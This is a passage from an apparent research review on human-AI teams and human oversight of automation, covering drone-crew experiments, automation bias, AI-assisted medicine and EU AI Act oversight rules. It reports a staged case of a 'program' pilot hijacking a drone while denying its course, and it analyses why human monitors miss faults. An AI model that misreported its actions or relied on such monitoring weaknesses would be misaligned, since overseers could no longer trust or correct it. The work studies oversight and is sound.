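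This arrangement depended on the operator roughly following the plan. If the operator did other tasks first, undid earlier work or changed the order of assembly, the robots would lose coordination. They could not work out what the operator was trying to do, and they had no planner that could start again from an unexpected arrangement of parts. For example, if the operator used the Mobile Manipulator to fix a beam that had come loose on a finished side, the other two robots might still be prepared for a step that was no longer next.

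Returning control carried a similar risk. The system assumed that the person had completed the assigned task and done nothing else, which Simmons and colleagues call "by no means a safe assumption". The person might have given up, gone on to another task, or finished in a way that broke a condition the robots relied on. A robot may then push a beam into a node that nobody is holding. The operator could intervene only by taking over, not by giving an instruction such as "use node B instead of node A". Simmons and colleagues planned to add such instructions later.

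### Why substitution worked

Substitution generally made the crew more reliable, but the conditions were favourable because most of the problems were visible. An operator could see on video that a beam had wedged at an angle, even if the robot's sensors could not detect it. In a software pipeline, by contrast, an error often looks just like correct work. In the supplier-payment example, replaying the log would not reveal that the transfer went to a fraudster.

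Work on the frame could also wait while the operator studied a problem. Once a robot had stopped to ask for help, a minute of study usually delayed the team by only a minute. There is less room for error when people take over robots in rougher places. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions, an operator recalled that people taking over manually had caused robots to roll over and damaged their hardware. With fast software, the takeover itself may be harmless but come too late, because other agents may use a faulty result before a person has opened it.

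Finally, the operators had the skill to do the work, which 14 hours of training had not given the novices. They were slower than the robots, but the task allowed for that. People can also do many of the tasks in a software pipeline, such as checking an invoice, but not at the agents' pace. Under Trestle's rule for requesting help, if an agent's attempt takes two seconds and succeeds 30% of the time, calling a person at once saves time only if the person can finish the task in less than seven seconds. A pipeline that used this rule would almost never call anyone, even if the person's work were much better.

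## A drone crew whose pilot was a person or a program

Trestle's robots could work with almost any operator because they checked only whether a task was complete. In a crew that coordinates by talking, each member also depends on what the others say and when they say it. Researchers at the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute in Mesa, Arizona, studied such a crew in a drone simulator, where the pilot could be a person or a program. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built the program, called the synthetic teammate, to work as the crew's colleague rather than a tool they supervised.

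Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe three roles:

- The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude restrictions at each point on it.
- The pilot controlled the drone's heading, altitude and speed.
- The photographer adjusted the camera and took pictures of the targets.

The crew exchanged typed messages during missions of up to 40 minutes, most of which had 11 or 12 targets. For each target, the navigator first had to tell the pilot about the target and its restrictions. The pilot and the photographer then had to agree on an altitude and speed that suited the camera. Finally, the photographer had to tell the other two whether the picture was good, so that the drone could move on.

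The researchers measured the timing of this sequence with a coordination score:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I is the time of the navigator's information, N the time of the negotiation, and F the time of the photographer's feedback. If the information comes 90 seconds before the feedback and the negotiation comes 30 seconds before the feedback, the score is 3. A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should, while a score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated without it. Mistakes usually delayed the crew rather than making them miss the target, because the photographer could ask the pilot to fly back.

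### Fitting the program into the crew

The old simulator software was hard to connect to the program, so the researchers rewrote it. The new version let a person or a program hold any of the three roles, which is what the interchangeability claim requires of software, but the researchers swapped only the pilot in their experiments.

The human crew members also had to adapt. Earlier crews had talked over an intercom, but the researchers switched to typed messages, partly because the program handled text better than speech. When they compared the two methods in 20 all-human crews, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, whereas they heard speech immediately. The crews that talked scored higher in every mission, though the difference was not statistically significant.

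People who flew with the program also received templates for their messages. A navigator was supposed to write "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target", and then give the speed, altitude and radius in full sentences. Abbreviations could confuse the program, and it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". The navigator also had to put everything into one message, because if the photographer asked for more altitude between two of the navigator's messages, the program might apply the request to the wrong target. The pilot's formal duties were the same, but the navigator and the photographer had to learn a new way of writing before the first mission, as critics of the substitution myth would expect.

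### Thirty crews, three kinds of pilot

The main experiment compared 30 crews, each of which flew five missions. The pilot was the program in ten crews, a novice in ten, and a trained experimenter in ten. The navigators and photographers were always novices.

The program was a model of human cognition with about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Unlike today's language models, it did not learn from examples.

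| Average | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 764 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The first three measures start at 1,000 points and subtract penalties. Crews lost points from the team score for alarms and warnings, missed targets and, above all, a low rate of good photographs. Pilots lost points from their own score for alarms and warnings, for visiting places in the wrong order and for straying off course. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), the research group's summary of its experiments, explains the score for efficiency at targets. A crew lost one point for each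 second it spent in the zone around a target and 200 points for a bad or missing photograph.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) concludes that crews with the program as pilot did as well overall as crews with a novice pilot, but handled targets less efficiently. They scored 46 points lower at targets, equivalent to 46 more seconds at each target or one more failed photograph for every four or five targets.

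The claim that the two kinds of crew did equally well overall is less secure. The difference in team scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.178), but ten crews per condition are too few to show that the conditions are equal. This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points in the novices' favour to 111 in the program's. Ten crews flew with the same program, and ten with an experimenter following the same script, so the results may not carry over to other programs or experts.

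The program also stopped responding in four of its 50 missions, even though its colleagues had written to it correctly and on time. The researchers treated the team scores for these missions as missing and used multiple imputation to estimate plausible values from the rest of the data. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how well the program flies when it works. But a pilot that stops responding in 8% of missions is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on it, and the average score largely hides this.

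The program's own score also fell between the first and fourth missions, while the novice pilots improved. A company that compared a person and a program on a single run would miss these changes.

### What the program failed to tell its colleagues

The program could fly well. In 120 test runs with simple simulated teammates, it scored 889 on average, compared with 767 for human pilots. With human teammates, its score dropped to 608.

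Cooke and her colleagues had a theory, interactive team cognition, that could explain such a drop. They argued that a team's thinking consists of the interactions among its members, and that these matter more to its success than what each member knows. If a navigator knows the restrictions at the next target but sends them after the pilot has agreed on an altitude, the crew has failed to use what one member knew, and testing each member alone would not reveal the problem.

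The researchers distinguish between "pulling" information, by asking for it, and "pushing" it, by offering it before anyone asks. As good crews gain experience, they push more and pull less. The program could request the information it needed, but it was poor at identifying what its crewmates needed and seldom sent it to them in time.

Cooke and colleagues therefore describe the program's crews as pulling information more than pushing it. Their counts suggest that these crews were also quieter. Crews with a novice pilot made 14.2 inquiries about their colleagues' status in the first mission and 7.4 in the fifth, as they learned what to tell each other. Crews with the program made 5.5 in the first and 5.8 in the fifth, and never developed the habit of anticipating one another. They did, however, repeat requests more often.

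The 2019 summary also compares how regular the crews' messages were. The researchers recorded who had sent a message in each minute, and calculated how much of the pattern consisted of repeated sequences, from 0% (it never repeats) to 100% (it repeats perfectly). Three example crews scored 52% with the program (a pattern the researchers call rigid), 34% with a novice (unstable) and 47% with the experimenter ("metastable"). The researchers argue that a metastable pattern helps a crew adapt. However, the program's example crew scored high partly because there were minutes when nobody wrote anything, and the gap between 47% and 52% is too small to explain much of the difference in performance.

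### One good pilot improved the whole crew

The experimenter had the same role and controls as the program and the novices. The main difference was that the experimenter had a script for asking colleagues the right questions at the right time. For example, a pilot who asks for the next target early gives the navigator time to answer and the photographer time to negotiate.

Crews with the experimenter as pilot scored 60% higher than crews with a novice pilot, and only the experimenter's crews improved significantly over the missions. Their odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews. Cooke and colleagues think that the navigator and photographer learned good coordination from the pilot without being explicitly taught. Part of the gain must have come from better flying, since the experimenter had the highest pilot score, but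 the large increase in status updates suggests that the navigator and photographer were working differently too.

Who fills one role can therefore change how people do their jobs in the others. When a skilled person takes over from a program, the benefit can extend well beyond that role, which favours substitution. A company that replaces such a person can also lose more than it expects. For example, a pilot's job description lists heading, altitude and speed, but it probably won't mention that the pilot's questions keep the navigator on schedule.

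### When people only believed the pilot was a program

In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, every pilot was a human participant who sat out of sight in a separate room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the crews that the pilot was a program, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person working elsewhere.

The label made almost no difference to the team score, which averaged 259 in crews who thought the pilot was human and 256 in those who thought it was a program. The crews also sent similar numbers of messages. But the crews who thought they had a program made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, nearly all of them from the navigator and photographer. By the last mission they also reported a lower workload. They rated the pilot more highly as a team member and were keener to work with the same one again.

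Cooke and colleagues attribute the extra suggestions to a need to control the machine. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference appeared mainly in two of the five missions and was significant only at the 10% level, where 5% is usual. In a later analysis of the experiment, *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) found that the crews who believed the pilot was a program planned less and performed worse. According to the 2019 summary, the poorer performance was in their efficiency at targets. Since the overall scores were nearly identical, the belief probably hurt performance only slightly.

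It is also unclear how many participants believed what they were told about the pilot. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers who had been told that their pilot was a program said they had at some point suspected it was a person. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have suggested this idea. If the participants did have doubts during the experiment, it probably underestimates the effect of labeling the pilot a program.

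Even a modest effect matters when a person replaces an agent. If a company doesn't tell the rest of the team about the change, they may keep treating the person as a machine, giving instructions when they should be planning together.

### A pilot that misreported its course

In the third experiment, a trained person played the program, using its limited vocabulary, so that the researchers could make the "program" fail on cue. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, report on 22 crews, each with two participants who believed they were working with a program. They flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart, and faced three kinds of trouble:

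- In a display failure, the pilot's or photographer's screen showed wrong or missing information. The crew had 400 seconds to get a good photograph anyway.
- In a pilot failure, the supposed program misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. The others had to keep sending it the correct information.
- In a hijacking, the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. The navigator or photographer had to notice and report this by chat, which would end the mission.

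Crews overcame 65% of display failures and 64% of pilot failures, but only nine of the 22 crews (41%) stopped the hijacked drone. According to the 2019 summary, crews got better at handling display failures over the missions and worse at handling pilot failures.

The participants had most of what they needed for control. Either of them could have the mission aborted with a single message. During training, the researchers had shown the navigator the forbidden place and explained what to do if the drone headed there. The hijacking took place in the last ten minutes of the final mission, so the crews had little time to respond, but still minutes rather than seconds. They lacked a pilot whose reports they could trust. A blank screen is an obvious sign that something is wrong, but a pilot that gives a false destination removes the usual reason to check. To notice the hijacking, a participant had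 to compare the pilot's messages with the drone's actual course while also trying to photograph targets.

The comparison is not quite fair, because crews could practise on display failures from the second mission onwards, whereas the hijacking happened once, during the busiest mission. With only 22 crews, the true success rate could be well above or below 41%. Still, more than half the crews missed a danger they had been trained to recognise.

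Complete trust in the pilot does not explain why they missed the hijacking. On a five-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that they wished they could keep an eye on the agent (4.2) than on their human colleague (3.3). Average trust in the agent fell from 4.1 after the first session to 3.5 after the second. McNeese and colleagues suggest that bad experiences in the first session carried over into the second, but the second questionnaire came after the hijacking, which could also have lowered trust. Participants who wanted to watch the agent more closely may not have had the time or attention to do it.

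### Faster agents and language-model teammates

Later programs have been much better at their own tasks than the synthetic pilot. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese, Schelble and colleagues used a game in which three players send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies. They compared teams of three people, two people and one agent, one person and two agents, and three agents, with ten teams of each kind. The agents had trained on over 200,000 rounds of a simulation and could play any role, but they could not chat.

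Mixed teams beat all-human teams, and teams made up only of agents scored highest. But when people rated how well their team understood its work and one another, the average fell from 75 out of 100 in all-human teams to 44 with one agent and 43 with two. The agents' silence probably explains much of this drop. Their silence hardly affected how well the teams did the work, but it would matter a great deal to a person who might have to take over from an agent, because a high team score would not help that person understand what the agent had been doing.

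Language models can hold a conversation, which removes the need for templates like the navigator's. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, updated October 2026), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an agent running GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, as a human partner could, but only a person could submit an advertisement. In this report's terms, the person was both a co-worker and an approver.

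People with an agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task, and fewer were social. They gave instructions and let the agent write. They each submitted 50% more advertisements, with better text, worse images and less variety. When the researchers ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two groups performed about equally well.

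Some of the extra output may reflect the approval rules, because two people both had to confirm an advertisement, while a person with an agent could submit one alone. The experiment took place in October 2024, so today's agents would probably write more of the text and choose better images. That would make the approver's position even stranger, since someone who seldom edits the work must decide whether it is good enough to publish.

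The participants did not learn what their partner was until afterwards, but of those who had an agent and answered the question, 94.5% had worked it out. Those who recognised the agent sent more messages, and more of them were about the task. The researchers did not control who recognised it, so this finding separates the effect of the belief from the effect of the agent's behaviour less cleanly than the drone experiment did. *When Trust Collides* (2025) tested the effect of belief more directly, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated at different rates and took different amounts of time to decide depending on whether the researchers described the partner as a human, a rule-based program or a language model.

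An agent can also change a team whose members don't know it is there. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-member groups without telling them that a teammate might be artificial. Some groups included one or two language-model agents, each of which was either supportive or contrarian during a ten-minute discussion.

People were poor at spotting the agents. Contrarian agents still lowered the quality of the discussion and people's psychological safety, meaning their sense that they could speak up without being punished. Supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after Yan and colleagues accounted for differences in how well people could detect the agents. This is a concern for teams that rely on a person to catch mistakes, because someone who feels less safe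 is probably slower to raise a doubt, though the experiment did not test that. A designer who adds a contrarian agent to make a team more critical might instead make people less willing to speak up.

Some of an agent's influence lasts after it has gone. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either warm or formal. In an interview with a person afterwards, each participant's remarks contained an average of 3.00 words that their own version had used and 2.79 that the other version had used. The effect is statistically significant but tiny, and it concerns vocabulary, not how people divide up work. If working habits persist in the same way, putting a person back into an agent's role will not immediately restore the way the team worked before. The others may still wait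 for questions instead of offering information, and the new member may have to teach them to volunteer it again while the work continues.

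## People who monitor automation: experiments on automation bias and lost awareness

Most of the drone crews missed a hijacking that the researchers had taught them to recognise. People who monitor automated systems have a similar job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people do this job badly. She argued that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

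Bainbridge reports that vigilance studies going back to 1950 found even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had this kind of job. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

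Even an attentive monitor may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The monitor can only ask whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

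Taking over from automation is harder still. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

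Automation can also hide a fault until most of the time budget is gone. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer cope. The plane then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

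Bainbridge did not think a person could help with failures that develop within seconds. In her view, a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and it should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Missed faults and bad advice

Bainbridge relied mostly on industrial experience and scattered earlier studies. In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how badly people monitor automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, either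 high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people were able to notice the failures, at least for half an hour, but missed them when other work needed their attention and nothing had recently prompted them to check the automation.

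A few years later, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when an aid gives advice as well as looking for problems. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, and told everyone that the gauges and map were always right.

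Each student faced 100 events in just over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Failing to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
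| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the total score. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would improve the total until it failed on roughly one event in five. A company that cares only about the number of correct responses should therefore keep the aid. But a company that employs a person to catch the aid's mistakes has to look at the 12 events where it failed, on which students with the aid gave less than half as many correct responses as students without it.

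The students followed nearly two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Excessive trust therefore doesn't fully explain their errors, which were more closely related to a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. That feeling had a correlation of 0.44 with omissions and 0.66 with commissions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) compares this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

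Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet the same pilots later wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

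Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined why people follow wrong advice. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most had not opened all the readings needed to check it. Others saw the contradictory readings and discounted them. The new experiments suggested that a third group opened the right readings but did not take in what they showed.

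This third kind of error is a problem for auditing human review. A company can require its reviewer to open the invoice before approving a payment, and log whether they did, but the log will look the same whether or not the reviewer noticed that the account numbers differed.

### Recovering after the automation fails

Even a monitor who notices a failure at once has to work out what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. The amount of awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think people lost awareness mainly because they switched from active to passive processing, and people understand a situation less well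 when they only read someone else's conclusions about it.

Designers might keep people aware of the situation by leaving them part of the work. Kaber and Endsley divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and defined ten levels of automation by how these parts were divided between person and computer. They tested the levels on 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. There were always too many boxes, so the students needed a strategy. In each of two ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times, and the students worked by hand for a minute each time.

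During normal operation, the students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped to think of strategies. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered from failures better if they had still been doing some of the physical work. Help with carrying out the strategy was therefore the most useful kind while the computer worked, but it left people least prepared for a failure.

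Manzey, Onnasch and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to compare that order with the order of the results. Tau is 1 if more automation always went with better results, −1 if it always went with worse ones, and 0 if there was no pattern.

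| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved people's performance while the automation worked and worsened it after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The effect was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only interprets a situation with automation that also recommends or chooses an action, where the correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery after a failure.

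The second figure is striking but weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery and members of the same team ran both. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. The general trade-off has much better support than the claim that it becomes severe at one particular point.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in real control rooms. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should observe the complex systems themselves. The objection has some merit, since most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Real operators know their systems better and have colleagues and procedures to help them. However, they may go months without seeing a failure, while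 a student in an experiment sees one within an hour.

### Thousands of reviews for each fault

People easily underestimate the effect of waiting for a rare fault. Suppose the company that pays its suppliers through agents has a person review every transfer. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each transfer checks 160 in an eight-hour day. If one transfer in 2,000 goes to a fraudster, the reviewer sees one of these about every twelve and a half working days.

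Let f be the share of transfers that are faulty and d the share of faulty transfers that the reviewer catches. The number of reviews for each fault caught is then

1 / (f · d)

Skitka's students caught 97% of the critical events without an aid and 59% with one. The table applies these rates to the reviewer. The last row is a hypothetical case in which better agents make a tenth as many mistakes and the reviewer, who now encounters about two a year, catches only 20% of them.

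| Faulty transfers | Detection rate | Reviews per fault caught | Hours of work per fault caught | Faulty transfers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 97% | 2,062 | 103 | 1 in 66,667 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 59% | 3,390 | 169 | 1 in 4,878 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

If the reviewer's detection rate drops from 97% to 59%, almost 14 times as many frauds get through, though the reviewer does the same amount of work. The reviewer's actual rate may be lower than 59%, because the students' aid failed often, leaving an event unannounced about every 11 minutes. It may also be higher, because the reviewer has no joystick to handle, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

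False alarms make the problem worse. If the reviewer wrongly sends back 1% of good transfers, they will make about 34 mistaken objections for every fraud they catch. The reviewer and their colleagues will soon expect objections to be wrong. People who approve the actions of coding agents face similar odds.

The company is about five times safer in the last row than in the middle row because its agents are better, even though its reviewer has become much worse at the job. Without any reviewer, one transfer in 20,000 would go to a fraudster, and the reviewer prevents only a fifth of those losses. Replacing a mediocre system and an alert monitor with an excellent system and an inattentive monitor can be worthwhile, but it does not keep people in control.

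The company would also struggle to find out how good its reviewer is. There are only about 20 real frauds a year in the first two rows and two in the last, and nobody may ever learn about the ones the reviewer missed. If the reviewer raises no objections for months, the agents may have made no mistakes, or the reviewer may have stopped looking.

### What helps, and by how much

The obvious remedies are to add a second person and to tell people to check the aid's advice. Skitka's group tested both in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which said they could check the advice, and others were told they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

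| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| Told they must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

Teaching people about the errors led them to follow a third fewer wrong instructions. The smaller drop among those who were told they must check could easily be due to chance. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person made a difference. The second person was supposed to help monitor but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, perhaps because wrong advice gives people something to check, whereas they don't know when to look if the automation gives no alert.

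*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that experts suffer from both. Skitka's result is consistent with this, since the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Making people answer for their results seems to help. In another experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. What people must answer for matters, because a reviewer who has to justify the number of payments processed per hour has a reason to check less.

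Participants in the life-support experiments relied more on the aid if it had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more than a run of correct advice did. A company could use this by planting fake faults among the real work. If one transfer in 50 were a harmless test, the reviewer would see about three a day, and the company could finally measure how often reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted tests avoid some of this problem if the reviewer knows about them and learns afterwards which faults were fake. However, they only measure how well people catch the kinds of fault that the company thought to plant.

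Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical, but she offered no measurements. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that people became better at detecting automation failures after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and that the benefit lasted after the automation resumed. For a pipeline, this would mean having a person take over the agent's role at regular intervals, even when nothing is wrong. This finding is one of the better arguments for interchangeable roles, though the company has to accept slower work during those periods.

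Designers can also always leave one essential part of the task to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with 12 professional pilots. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. In another, the computer did everything. When the pilots kept the final decision, they responded faster on a separate monitoring task. They also steered more accurately with either kind of automation than by hand.

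The improvements mostly use up the time that automation was meant to save. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made the overall system perform worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer's decisions. She also observed that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, since its operators get the least practice.

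### Doctors who work with AI

Modern AI gives users reasons along with its advice, which could make errors easier to spot or make wrong answers more convincing. Medicine provides some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare doctors' decisions with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

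For a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with sound advice scored 85%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the group given those errors scored about 28 points lower on them.

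Both experiments show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how often patients would come to harm, because errors were far more common than they would be in a good clinical system. The doctors had the same case notes or images whether the advice was right or wrong, and they had the training to reach the right answer. Of the five conditions of control, they had information, skill and authority, but lost some of their independence as soon as they read the advice.

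Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they still examined without it in the three months after.

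The researchers did not assign the doctors or patients at random, so part of the drop may come from differences between the patients or from a heavier workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire, so the doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing out suspicious areas and searched less actively when it was off. The result for the patient is the same in either case. The drop also matters for any plan that relies on people as a backup, because measurements of how well they worked before the automation arrived may be out of date within months.

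### Article 14 and the law's reliance on monitors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

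These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Training Skitka's students about the bias reduced one kind of error by a third but did not reduce the other. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match from a biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but they worked side by side on a shared screen. Two people who check separately may do better, provided that neither checks less carefully because the other will also look.

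Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do this, and that the policies do harm as a result. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives could then review the decision.

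One reply is that the AI Act already requires more than having a person present. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Designers can also use Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight as a standard. On this view, people did poorly in the laboratory because designers gave them a bad role, and they could do better in a better one. The experiments on planted failures, manual practice and shared tasks offer some support for that, although none of those measures brought people close to catching everything.

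Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, takes a position between the two in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with limited terms, collective decisions, and other people who check their work. This makes the human part of the system more robust, but it requires more people and therefore more time, so it suits decisions about welfare claims better than decisions about payments that leave in ten minutes.

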